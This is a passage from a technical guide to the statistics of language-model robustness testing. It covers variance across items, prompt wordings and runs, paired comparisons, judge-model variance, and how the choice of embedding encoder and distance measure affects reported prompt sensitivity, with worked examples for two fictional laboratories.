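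In this example, wordings and the interaction account for 21% of the variance of single answers. If the laboratory used many wordings but ran each prompt only once, it would also count the run variance and report a brittleness share of about 42%.

Messing found that prompts mattered much less for the mean on MMLU than Brittlebench's shares might suggest. Differences between items caused about 80% of the variance of the mean, and all the terms involving prompts caused only 2.7%. Both results can be right, because an interaction that changes many individual answers can largely cancel out in an average over items. The two studies also used different perturbations. Accuracy across Messing's four prompt versions ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If the wordings in the example varied that little, using ten of them would lower the standard error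 from 2.3 to 1.7 points, a smaller gain than before.

Messing also compared three ways to spend a fixed number of model calls. Running one prompt three times on each item gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan based on estimated variances, which used new items first and added wordings when the items ran out. At larger budgets, this plan had about half the error of testing every item once with a single prompt. Each laboratory has to estimate its own variances before copying the plan, because adding wordings sooner could work better with a different set of perturbations.

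### How many repeats are worth running

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated runs can narrow confidence intervals on programming tasks. They ran 16 models on 99 recent problems, five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, which left little randomness to average out. Even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

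These limits depend on the temperature, which was 0.3 for most models. A higher temperature or more problems of medium difficulty would make repeats more useful. Repeats can also save money when new problems are expensive to write and check. Zhou and colleagues calculate the best number of runs for one prompt as:

best R = √(run variance × cost of a new item / (item variance × cost of a run))

If a new item costs as much as 100 runs, the formula gives six runs per item for the run and item variances in the 500-item example. In a robustness test, though, the laboratory can usually use those runs to test new wordings instead of repeating the same one.

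Estimating the run variance requires at least some repeats. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs of each prompt. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) also tries to save runs. It treats prompt templates as if they were test items and uses a small number of runs to estimate how much performance varies between templates.

Tests scored by a judge model need extra variance terms for the judge. Messing studied 141 replies to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using three judges and several judging prompts. The choice of judge and its interactions with items and judging prompts accounted for 73% of the variance of the mean. Compared with one judge and one judging prompt, three judges and three judging prompts lowered the standard error by 49% with nine times as many judge calls. Three judges, five judging prompts and eight runs lowered it by only 5% more, with 120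 times as many calls as the single-judge setup. Three judges are too few to estimate the variance between judges precisely, but the 73% share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out each judge in turn.

A and B's flattery test would probably benefit more from extra judges than from extra business plans. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about comparing two systems. If a judge consistently favours one system, adding items doesn't reduce the error this causes.

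### Matching the standard error to the claim

The right standard error depends on whether the laboratory makes the narrow claim, about the items and wordings it tested, or the broad one, which also covers new ones. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report also known as AI 800-3, call the two versions for test items benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy has a smaller standard error because the choice of items is no longer a source of uncertainty. The same reasoning applies to wordings. For the 500-item example, the standard errors are:

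| Claim | Terms included | 1 wording, 1 run | 10 wordings, 1 run | 10 wordings, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These items, these wordings | runs | 1.0 point | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| These items, new wordings | runs, wordings, interaction | 2.4 points | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| New items, new wordings | all four | 3.0 points | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Extra runs help much more with the narrowest claim, where chance is the only remaining source of uncertainty. None of these figures includes differences between laboratories.

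A common mistake is to treat every answer as independent. The largest design in the example produces 50,000 answers, but they come from only 500 items and 10 wordings, so the formula for independent scores understates the standard error. It gives 0.2 points, about an eighth of the correct figure for new items and new wordings. Zhou and colleagues found the same error when they pooled five runs of each programming problem. The pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems, but about twice the correct width for the problems in the test.

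Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They compared simple averages with generalised linear mixed models, which estimate a model's ability and the difficulty of each item together. In a basic version, the chance p that a model solves an item follows this equation:

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The laboratory assumes that the difficulties come from a common distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates the distribution's mean and variance from the scores. On GPQA Diamond, this method's estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to the simple averages, but its confidence intervals were narrower. The extra precision depends on the assumptions, so a laboratory should check that they fit its data.

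NIST's *New Report*, an online summary of the work, gives an example of why it is useful to separate variation between items from variation between runs. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with questions about small tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Their accuracy varied more from one question to another on the table task, while on the argument task they more often gave both right and wrong answers to the same question. Reporting only the averages would hide this difference.

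To apply this method to robustness, a laboratory would also need terms for wordings and the interaction. Messing's statistical model includes both, but it mainly uses scores rather than their log-odds.

### Comparing results on the same items

When two models or two wordings are tested on the same items, a laboratory should use a paired comparison, which means calculating the difference on each item before averaging. Hard items tend to be hard in both conditions, so much of the variation between items cancels out.

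For example, B's accuracy fell from 82% on the original items to 81% on the paraphrases, a difference of four items out of 400. If B treated the two results as if they came from separate sets of items, the drop of 1 point would have a standard error of 2.7 points. The paired standard error depends on how many answers changed. If b answers went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, it is:

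paired standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

If 22 answers became wrong and 18 became right, the standard error is 1.6 points. If only four answers changed, all from right to wrong, it is 0.5 points. B can't calculate the standard error from the two accuracies, so it needs to keep the item-level scores.

The same approach works for a mean drop over many wordings. If the laboratory runs the original prompt as many times as each variant, the variance of the drop is:

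variance of the drop = (s_IP + s_e/R)(1 + 1/P)/I + s_P/P

The item variance s_I has disappeared. With 500 items, 10 wordings and 2 runs, the standard error of the drop is 1.4 points, compared with 2.8 if the laboratory ignores the pairing. To compare two models' robustness, the laboratory can calculate each model's drop on every item, then average the difference between the two drops across items.

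Zhou and colleagues compared models by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the existing results. For each sample, they drew 99 problems at random, allowing repeats, and used the same problems for every model. They then resampled the runs within each problem. Even with the same problems drawn for every model, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard were too close to separate at the 95% level, including all the pairs in the top three.

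Sclar and colleagues found that a format that lowers one model's score often doesn't lower another's. Testing two models on the same wordings therefore cancels less of the variation than it would if formats affected both models alike, so paired comparisons still need many wordings.

### Giving each item its own wording

A laboratory that lacks the compute to run ten wordings of every item can instead vary the wording from item to item. In *Instance-level Randomization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose randomising every factor that affects the score, such as the solved examples, separately for each item, and averaging the results of several such experiments. They report that this achieved similar robustness to earlier methods with less than half the compute.

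In the 500-item example, the standard error is 3.0 points if every item uses the same wording, because an unusually hard wording lowers the whole score. If each item gets its own random wording, hard and easy wordings largely cancel out, and the standard error falls to 2.2 points for the same 500 model calls. With only ten wordings shared among the items, it is 2.3 points. A laboratory comparing two models should give both the same wording of each item so that it can still make a paired comparison.

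The drawback is that each wording is tested on few items. With ten wordings and 500 items, each wording gets about 50, so its score has a standard error of about 7 points, which is too imprecise to find the worst wording or measure the range. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that the top-ranked prompt often changed when the testing budget was small. A laboratory that wants to report the worst case should test all its items under every wording.

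### The minimum to report

The table shows what a laboratory should publish, with fictional entries for the 500-item example. A laboratory that ran each prompt only once should write "not estimated" for the run variance and describe its brittleness share as an upper bound.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | accuracy on new items and new wordings of the same kinds |
| Design | 500 items × 10 wordings × 2 runs; no missing results |
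| Accuracy on the original prompts | 62.0%, from 2 runs |
| Mean accuracy over wordings | 60.0%, standard error 1.8 points |
| Mean drop | 2.0 points, paired standard error 1.4 points |
| Range | 6 points over 10 wordings, original not included |
| Variance over items | 0.14 |
| Variance over wordings | 0.0004, a standard deviation of 2 points |
| Interaction variance | 0.05 |
| Run variance | 0.05 |
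| Brittleness share | 21% of total variance, with run variance removed from the prompt part |
| Comparison with another model | paired difference on the same items and wordings, with its standard error |
| Data | a file with the score for every item, wording and run |

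## Choosing a distance between texts

The variance calculations need a score for every answer. If a test has no answer key, a laboratory can measure distances between texts instead, but which of two changes is larger can depend on which of the common distances it uses.

### Prompt distance and answer distance

A laboratory can measure two distances for every variant. The prompt distance is how far the perturbation moved the prompt, and the answer distance is how far the model's answer moved in response. The 0.20 and 0.35 that A and B published are answer distances. Suppose both had used the same encoder, and answers to the typo variants had moved 0.12 in A's test and 0.30 in B's. A misspelt one word per prompt and B misspelt three, so the answers would have moved 0.12 per misspelt word for A and 0.10 for B.

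Dividing one distance by the other gives a measure of sensitivity:

sensitivity ratio = answer distance / prompt distance

Mathematicians call the smallest upper limit on this ratio, over all pairs of inputs, a function's Lipschitz constant. The ratio becomes unstable when the prompt distance is close to zero, as in the last row here:

| Perturbation | Prompt distance | Answer distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
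| Paraphrase | 0.200 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| New layout | 0.100 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Typo | 0.002 | 0.04 | 20 |

The mean of the three ratios is 6.9. If the encoder had given the typo a distance of 0.001 instead of 0.002, the mean would be 13.6, even though the model's answers would be the same. Some encoders convert all text to lower case, so a layout change that only adds capitals has a prompt distance of zero and its ratio is undefined.

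Random variation between runs makes this worse. If two runs of the original prompt give answers 0.04 apart, the typo may have had no effect. The laboratory can subtract 0.04 from each answer distance, which reduces the ratios to 0.1, 0.1 and 0. But an error of 0.002 in the 0.04 estimate would change the typo's ratio by 1.

A safer summary is the total answer distance divided by the total prompt distance. In the table it is 0.50, and it barely changes if the typo's prompt distance is halved. Another remedy is to hold the denominator constant. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines local sensitivity as the largest shift in a model's output probabilities after the smallest possible edit. The drawback is that all single edits count as equal, whether they misspell "train" or change 17:05 to 17:06.

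The laboratory also has to say how it summarised the ratios. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the average shift over a set of perturbations from the worst case, which is always at least as large. The gap can be wide. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) reports an experiment on a different kind of perturbation, small changes to a model's next-word probabilities. One line fitted to all the data had a slope of 0.04, but the 95th percentile of the individual ratios was 1.5.

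Even the choice between angle and cosine distance affects the measured robustness. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) notes that when the angle θ between two embeddings is small, their cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, is about θ²/2. If a perturbation turns the prompt's embedding by 0.02 radians and the answer's by 0.2, the ratio of the answer's change to the prompt's is 10 in angles but about 100 in cosine distances.

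### Five distances on the same answers

These are the main candidates. In the formulas, a and b are embeddings, P and Q are a model's output probabilities before and after the perturbation, and M is the average of P and Q.

| Distance | Formula | What changes it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | character edits / characters in the longer text | spelling, layout, length | meaning |
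| Token-level distance | token edits / tokens in the longer text | any replaced, added or missing token | whether the new token means the same |
| Cosine distance | 1 − a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖) | wording and topic, as the encoder represents them | small edits that reverse the meaning |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) | the model's confidence, even if its answer stays the same | whether two different outputs mean the same |
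| Judge's verdict | share of verdicts that say "different meaning" | meaning, if the judge is right | the size of the change |

KL(P‖M) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P × log(P/M) over all possible outputs.

The next table applies the formulas to three pairs of answers. The first pair differs by a number and the second by "not". The third pair expresses the same time in different units.

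| Distance | "The journey takes 145 minutes." / "The journey takes 165 minutes." | "The plan is sound." / "The plan is not sound." | "The journey takes 145 minutes." / "The journey takes 2 hours 25 minutes." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 1/30 = 0.03 | 4/22 = 0.18 | 9/37 = 0.24 |
| Token-level distance | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Cosine distance | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Judge's verdict, if correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |

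The tokens here are whole words. The cosine row encodes each text by counting how often each word occurs, so a trained encoder would give different values. All three text distances are largest for the harmless change of units. Only the judge, which can make mistakes, separates that change from the two changes of meaning.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares probabilities, so it does not apply to a pair of finished texts. Suppose that after "The journey takes", the model gives 145 a probability of 0.7, 165 a probability of 0.2, and everything else 0.1. With a perturbed prompt, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.13 with logarithms to base 2 and 0.09 with natural logarithms. Some software reports the square root, which is 0.37 in base 2. A laboratory that writes only "Jensen–Shannon" could mean any of these.

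Edit and token distances also do not account for where in the prompt a change falls. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models a row of 190 zeros, altered some of them, and checked whether the next token changed. Changes near the start had almost no effect, and those in the middle had less effect than later ones. Two prompts can therefore be equally far from the original but affect the model very differently.

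The cosine distances of successive perturbations can't be added to get the total distance. If one perturbation turns an embedding by 30 degrees and a second turns it by another 30 in the same direction, each step has a cosine distance of 0.13, but the distance between the original and final embeddings is 0.50. A laboratory that combines perturbations should measure the final variant against the original, or use angles, for which the total never exceeds the sum of the steps.

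### Distances inside the tested model

A laboratory with access to a model's parameters can skip the encoder and measure how far the perturbation moves the model's internal activations. This works for comparing perturbations on one model, but it doesn't provide a common scale for two models.

The first source of difference between laboratories is the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. If a tokeniser keeps "145" whole in a five-token text, replacing 145 with 165 changes one token in five, a distance of 0.20. If it splits numbers into digits, the same text has seven tokens and the same edit changes one of them, a distance of 0.14. Replacing 145 with 260 still gives 0.20 under the first tokeniser but 0.43 under the second, because all three digits change. Laboratories can avoid this discrepancy by counting whole words or by using one named tokeniser for every model.

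Researchers can also measure the distance between hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. The straight-line distance depends on the length of these lists, or width, which differs between models. If a perturbation changes every number by 0.01, the distance is 0.64 in a model of width 4,096 and 0.91 in one of width 8,192. The distance also depends on the scale of the numbers, which is arbitrary. A developer could often multiply one layer's outputs by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten, making the distance ten times larger without changing the model's answers.

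Cosine similarity removes the overall scale, but the result still depends on the layer. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average similarity of randomly chosen words in the early models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The average would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer, because the vectors crowd into a narrow cone. The crowding also varies between models. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) found the vectors of BERT and XLNet more spread out than those of GPT-2 and ELECTRA.

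Ethayarajh corrects for the clustering of vectors in a narrow cone by subtracting each layer's average cosine similarity between random words. A similarity of 0.95 is high if random words average 0, but lower than chance if they average 0.99. After the subtraction, zero means chance similarity in every layer, but the layers' scores are still on different scales. Identical vectors would score 0.4 in a layer that averages 0.6, and 0.01 in a layer that averages 0.99.

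The laboratory must also turn the token vectors into one vector for the text, a step called pooling. It can average them or take only the last one. In a text of 100 tokens, changing one token's vector shifts the average by a hundredth as much, while the last token's vector may shift a lot or hardly at all.

Output probabilities always add up to 1, but models with different tokenisers spread them over different vocabularies, so their next-token divergences are not directly comparable. In the example where a perturbation shifted the model's preference from 145 to 165, the next-token divergence is 0.13 if the tokeniser keeps numbers whole. A second model with the same preferences but single-digit tokens would write "1" first either way, so its next-token divergence would be zero. The laboratory should calculate the probability of each whole answer before comparing the models, which gives a divergence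 of 0.13 for both. It needs the developer to provide those probabilities, and many commercial services return only a few or none.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, connect movement inside the model with movement in its output. They use a first-order approximation, which treats the model as a straight line near the original prompt. For an output f, such as the log probability of a token, and an internal vector x, such an approximation leads to a limit of this form:

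size of the change in f ≤ ‖gradient of f‖ × ‖x′ − x‖

The gradient measures how steeply f changes with x. If a developer scaled x up by a factor of ten, the distance would grow tenfold and the gradient would shrink tenfold, so their product would stay the same. The product is therefore a better basis for comparison than the raw distance. Liu and Chu report that their limit correlates strongly with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. But the product relies on a straight-line approximation, which is only reliable for small changes in x, and a paraphrase can change x a lot.

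### Why encoders disagree

An outside encoder treats every model's answers in the same way, so most laboratories use one. The distances then depend on the encoder instead of the tested model. A cosine of 0.8 matches a human similarity rating of 0.763 out of 1 with one encoder and 0.189 with another, according to Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*

Part of the reason is how developers train encoders. In contrastive training, the encoder learns to give matching texts a higher cosine than texts that don't match. Training divides each cosine by a setting called the temperature (unrelated to the temperature that controls word choice) and then exponentiates the result. A lead of 0.05 in cosine therefore multiplies the odds of picking the right match by e^(0.05/temperature). That factor is 2.7 at a temperature of 0.05 and 148 at 0.01, so an encoder trained at 0.01 can tell texts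 apart almost perfectly while all its cosines stay in a narrow, high band. Tacheny gives E5, a widely used encoder trained at 0.01, as an example of how training choices set the level of the scores.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raises a more fundamental objection, that the cosine between two embeddings can depend on arbitrary scaling. The paper studies simple recommendation models, which predict whether a user will like an item from the dot product of their embeddings (the sum of the products of corresponding numbers). Suppose two items have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. Multiplying the first number of every item's embedding by 3 and dividing the first number of every user's by 3 leaves every dot product, and so every prediction, unchanged. The two items' embeddings become (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose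 cosine is 0.8, although nothing in the training favours one version over the other.

Steck and colleagues proved this for linear models trained with one common penalty on large values. A second common penalty gives a unique answer, though not necessarily a meaningful one. The researchers expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but did not test any.

Bouhsine replies that the freedom disappears if developers scale every embedding to length 1 during training, as contrastive methods usually do, which would rule out the item (3, 1). Scaling the embeddings after training doesn't help, because their directions are already damaged. Scaling during training answers the objection for most current text encoders, but it doesn't make two encoders' scores agree. E5's scores are crowded because of how its developers trained it, not because of a lack of normalisation.

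Even with the same encoder, two laboratories can get different distances if they prepare the texts differently:

- **Prefix.** E5 expects "query:" before each text, and some newer encoders expect a written instruction. A laboratory that leaves it out is using the encoder in a way its developers did not intend.
- **Pooling.** One encoder may average its token vectors, while another, such as BGE, uses the vector of a special token at the start. Software that applies the wrong method still returns a number.
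- **Length.** An encoder cuts off text beyond its limit. Averaging also dilutes changes. If a reply has ten sentences whose embeddings are all at right angles, replacing one with an unrelated sentence gives a cosine distance of 0.1, compared with 1 for a reply of one sentence. Tacheny embeds long texts sentence by sentence and gives more weight to sentences close to the average, which is another choice to record.
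- **Normalisation.** As of April 2025, OpenAI's and Google's embedding services returned vectors of length 1, but many others did not, according to *Semantics at an Angle* (2025). This doesn't affect the cosine, but it does affect dot products and straight-line distances.

### Whether encoders register quantities

The answers to the train question differ mainly in their numbers, so A and B need an encoder that places 145 minutes closer to 150 minutes than to 900 minutes. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tests 24 encoders on short phrases such as "5 meters". Physical measurements suit this test because the true distances between them are indisputable.

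The phrases covered length, mass, volume and time, over five ranges that included 0 to 10, values up to 100,000, and negative numbers. For each phrase, the researchers ranked the others by cosine similarity and compared the ranking with the true differences, using Kendall's τ. They also calculated how often the encoder ranked the closer of two quantities first.

| Encoder | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
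|---|---|---|
| Best (multilingual-e5-large-instruct) | 0.50 | 75% |
| Average of 24 | 0.36 | 68% |
| Worst (embeddinggemma-300m) | 0.25 | 63% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% |

Newer and larger encoders were not clearly better. The largest of three Qwen3 encoders, with 8 billion parameters, scored slightly below the other two. In both encoders the researchers examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", presumably because 2.5 and 7.5 both end in ".5". Neither handled unit conversions reliably. This affects A and B directly because their model sometimes answers "2 hours 25 minutes".

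To test the role of spelling, Opitz and Michail compared 50 random whole numbers and 50 random decimals. For 19 of the 24 encoders, similarity correlated more strongly with character-level edit distance than with the difference in size. Some margins were small (0.28 against 0.26 for all-mpnet-base-v2), but for embeddinggemma-300m the correlations were 0.52 and 0.03.

The cosine gives every coordinate the same weight, so it might hide information that is present in the embeddings. Training a linear model to predict the true distances from the differences between embeddings raised the average τ on held-out phrases only from 0.33 to 0.36, and τ fell for five encoders. A more flexible model might recover more of the information. But rescaling the cosine with an increasing function can't help, because it keeps the order of the pairs, and that order is wrong.

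The phrases contained little besides a number and a unit, so the results may not carry over exactly to full sentences. In a longer answer, though, the number is an even smaller part of the text. For numerical answers, A and B should extract the value, convert it to minutes and report the difference, which is 20 minutes for "165 minutes" and zero for "2 hours 25 minutes".

### A composite score with hand-set weights

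Each distance misses something, so a laboratory may want to combine several. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, did this to measure how far an edited prompt was from the original. They gave six models 50 programming problems and edited the descriptions in three ways: deleting words, replacing a common word with obscure jargon, or swapping a crucial word, such as "max" for "min". They then ran the models' programs on the tests for the original problem. A program that still passed suggested that the model had ignored the edit.

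Their composite score for an edited prompt is:

Δ = 0.40 × E + 0.60 × (1 − B) + 0.40 × C + 0.70 × S

E is the earth mover's distance between the sentences' embeddings, the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. B is BERTScore, which matches each word in one text to the most similar word in the other. C is the probability that the two texts contradict each other or are unrelated, as estimated by a language model trained to compare statements. S is the average cosine distance between corresponding stretches of the texts.

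The paper does not explain the weights, which affect the results. Consider two fictional edits:

| Edit | E | 1 − B | C | S | Δ | Δ with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "max" to "min" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| New jargon | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

With the published weights, the two edits have the same Δ, although one reverses the task and the other hardly contradicts it. If the four weights were equal, with the same total, the reversal would move the prompt further. A reader who sees only Δ can't tell the edits apart, so a laboratory that uses a composite should also publish the components.

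The scale is also unclear. The paper describes Δ as running from 0 for identical texts to 1 for unrelated ones, but the weights add up to 2.10, so the score could exceed 1 unless the researchers rescaled it. BERTScore has a known bias. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues) found that cosines between BERT embeddings understate the similarity of frequent words.

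Ismailov and Asanova report that Δ was the strongest predictor of whether models ignored the jargon, with a Cohen's d of −0.61. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by their standard deviation. According to a footnote, a negative value means the score was larger when the model ignored the edit. The caption of the results chart gives the opposite meaning, but the main text is consistent with the footnote.

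They also measured an answer distance for the models that explain their reasoning. In the jargon test, more than half of the explanations that moved by 0.30 or more in cosine distance came with programs that still passed the original tests. A laboratory that measured only the explanations would have reported a large change in behaviour.

### Testing whole distributions of answers

To separate a perturbation's effect from chance, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare many answers at once. Their test has four steps:

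1. Collect k answers to the original prompt and k to the perturbed one.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of original answers, then of every original answer with every perturbed answer.
3. Measure how much the two lists of similarities differ, using Jensen–Shannon divergence. The result, ω, is the effect size.
4. Pool all 2k answers, split them at random into two new groups of k, and recalculate ω. Repeat this B times.

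If the perturbation had no effect, the original split is just another random split, and its ω should not stand out. The p-value is the proportion of splits that reach the original ω, counting the original itself:

p = (1 + number of random splits with ω at least as large)/(1 + B)

With three answers per prompt, there are only 20 possible splits, so no result can be statistically significant at the 5% level. With ten, there are 184,756. The number of random splits drawn also limits the p-value, which can't fall below 0.01 with 99 splits. The test needs no answer key, so it suits A and B's flattery test, and reshuffling saved answers requires no extra model calls.

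The test can only detect changes that the similarity measure registers. If an encoder hardly distinguishes 145 minutes from 165, the test may find no effect even when every answer goes from right to wrong. Rauba and colleagues therefore warn that a negative result doesn't prove that the distributions are the same.

Their own experiments show how much the results depend on the encoder. They put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian" before a medical question. The table gives ω for three of the eight roles, with an asterisk where p was below 0.05.

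| Role | ada-002 | Jasper | Stella | Kalm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.21 | 0.07* | 0.07* | 0.03* |
| Comedian | 0.24 | 0.36* | 0.31* | 0.23* |
| Child | 0.33* | 0.48* | 0.41* | 0.35* |

Only three of the eight roles had a significant effect with ada-002, an OpenAI encoder, while all eight did with each of the other three encoders. Rauba and colleagues emphasise that the pattern across roles is similar, and "child" has the largest effect with every encoder. But a laboratory testing the "doctor" role would find a significant effect with the other three encoders and not with ada-002.

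An ω of 0.21 was not significant with ada-002, while an ω of 0.03 was significant with Kalm. Finite samples give a positive ω even when a perturbation has no effect, and its size depends on k and on how the laboratory bins the similarities. Such a large gap suggests that k or the binning also differed between the experiments, though the paper reports neither. Laboratories should publish the average ω of the random splits next to the observed ω, so that readers can see how far the observed value exceeds chance.

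The measure of difference used in step 3 also affects the results. In another experiment, effects were significant for two of the eight roles under Jensen–Shannon divergence but for all eight under three versions of energy distance, which is based on average distances between samples. This does not fit the paper's summary that significance decisions were consistent across measures.

The test may also miss real changes. In another experiment, the researchers altered patients' details in ways that should or should not change the medical advice. They report in a conference poster that, with false alarms limited to 5%, the test detected at most 23% of the changes that should have mattered, depending on the model. The models may not have adjusted their advice, or the test may have missed the adjustments. Someone would have to read the answers to tell which.

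A second laboratory would need more than the papers contain to reproduce either method:

| | Composite score | Hypothesis test |
|---|---|---|
| Published | formula, weights, dataset | algorithm, name of the main encoder, code |
| Texts needed | every original and edited prompt | all 2k answers for each perturbation |
| Models to identify | the encoders behind E and S, the model behind BERTScore, the exact contradiction model | the exact encoder version, and continued access to it |
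| Settings to state | length of the stretches compared in S, any rescaling of Δ, the sign of Cohen's d | k, B, bins, base of the logarithm, whether ω is a square root |

The saved answers are the most valuable item for the hypothesis test because a second laboratory can use them to rerun the analysis with any encoder, even if the tested model is no longer available.

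## Putting distances on a common scale

Encoders rank pairs of texts by similarity in largely the same order, but their cosines cover different ranges. Tacheny measured this with six widely used encoders and 1,379 sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark, a dataset of human similarity ratings. Each encoder ranked the pairs in much the same order as people did, with Spearman correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. But pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating between 0.189 and 0.763 out of 1, depending on the encoder. When a cosine of at least 0.8 counted as similar, 17.5% of the pairs passed with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 84.5% with gte-base. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher.

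Laboratories A and B used different encoders, so their distances of 0.20 and 0.35 are in different units. How the laboratories can convert these distances to a common scale depends on what data they have kept.

| What the laboratories have | What they can do |
|---|---|
| the text of every answer | embed all the answers again with one encoder |
| only average distances, and access to their encoders | rescale between a floor and a ceiling |
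| the cosine of every pair, and human ratings of similar pairs | fit a calibration map |
| embeddings, but no texts | align the embedding spaces |

### One encoder for every laboratory

The simplest remedy is for the laboratories to exchange their answers and embed them all with one pinned encoder. Pinning means fixing everything that affects the output, including the exact version, prefix, pooling method, length limit and software. An open-weight encoder suits this better than a commercial service, because the laboratories can store its parameters and record their hash. They can also share a check file of, say, 20 text pairs with their cosines to four decimal places, and a laboratory that can't reproduce those values has set something up differently.

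Embedding the answers takes little compute. A has 8,000 answers to embed, from 400 items in four versions run five times each, and B has 1,600. Tacheny ran all six encoders locally.

Suppose A and B both use encoder 1. A's distance stays at 0.20 and B's falls from 0.35 to 0.22, so the choice of encoder explains 0.13 of the 0.15 gap. The remaining 0.02 must come from something else, such as B's heavier typos or the solved examples in its prompts. If A's answers would reveal private test items, A can run the pinned encoder itself and publish only the distances.

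If all the laboratories use one encoder, however, they also share its errors. In *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software*, Talukder, Alam and Azim (2026) studied software for devices such as microwave ovens and checked 40 pairs of functions that their automatic compatibility tests had rejected. Twelve of the pairs had a cosine of at least 0.90 but could not replace each other, because they controlled different hardware. In one pair, with a cosine of 0.96, one function read a sensor input and the other operated a light and a buzzer. Laboratories that used the same encoder on such texts would all get the same misleading result, and their agreement could look like confirmation.

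The laboratories should therefore repeat the calculation with a second encoder. If it gives 0.31 for A and 0.30 for B, the small difference found with encoder 1 has reversed, and neither laboratory should claim that one set of answers moved further.

It makes sense to choose a second encoder with a different base model. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared encoders without converting their embeddings. GTE and E5 both build on the language model BERT. When the researchers looked for the closest of 8,192 E5 embeddings to a text's GTE embedding, they nearly always found the same text. Matches between GTE and GTR, which builds on T5 instead, were no better than chance. Encoders as similar as GTE and E5 may well share blind spots. Even an unrelated encoder won't fix a weakness that most encoders have, such as the poor ordering of quantities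 that Opitz and Michail found.

### Rescaling between a floor and a ceiling

If the laboratories can't share texts or a common encoder, each can measure the range that its own encoder uses. The floor is the average distance between repeated answers to the same prompt. The ceiling is the average distance between answers to unrelated prompts. The rescaled distance is:

rescaled distance = (distance − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

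A value of 0 means that the answers moved no further than they do when the laboratory repeats a prompt. A value of 1 means that they moved as far apart as answers to unrelated questions. Here are two fictional encoders, one with a wide range of distances and one with a narrow range:

| Encoder | Distance | Floor | Ceiling | Rescaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 |
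| Narrow | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10/0.20 = 0.50 |

The wide encoder's distance is about twice as large before rescaling and half as large afterwards.

This method also works on published averages, because a straight-line formula gives the same result whether a laboratory applies it before or after averaging. Suppose encoder 1 has a floor of 0.05 and a ceiling of 0.65, and encoder 2 has a floor of 0.15 and a ceiling of 0.95. A's 0.20 and B's 0.35 would then both become 0.25.

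There is a precedent in BERTScore, the word-matching measure of similarity, whose scores fell within a narrow range that made them hard to read. For each language and underlying model, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (*BERTScore*, 2019) calculated the average score, b, of a million pairs of randomly chosen sentences. They then replaced each score R with (R − b)/(1 − b). If b is 0.85, a score of 0.94 becomes 0.60. In terms of distance, this divides 1 − R by 1 − b, which is the floor-and-ceiling formula with a floor of zero. They introduced the rescaling only to make scores more readable and point out that it doesn't change how BERTScore ranks systems. They did not claim that it makes scores from different models interchangeable.

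The choice of floor matters most when a laboratory compares two language models. Suppose the ceiling is 0.82, and repeated answers are 0.02 apart for a steady model and 0.20 apart for an erratic one. After a perturbation, the distances are 0.06 for the steady model and 0.23 for the erratic one.

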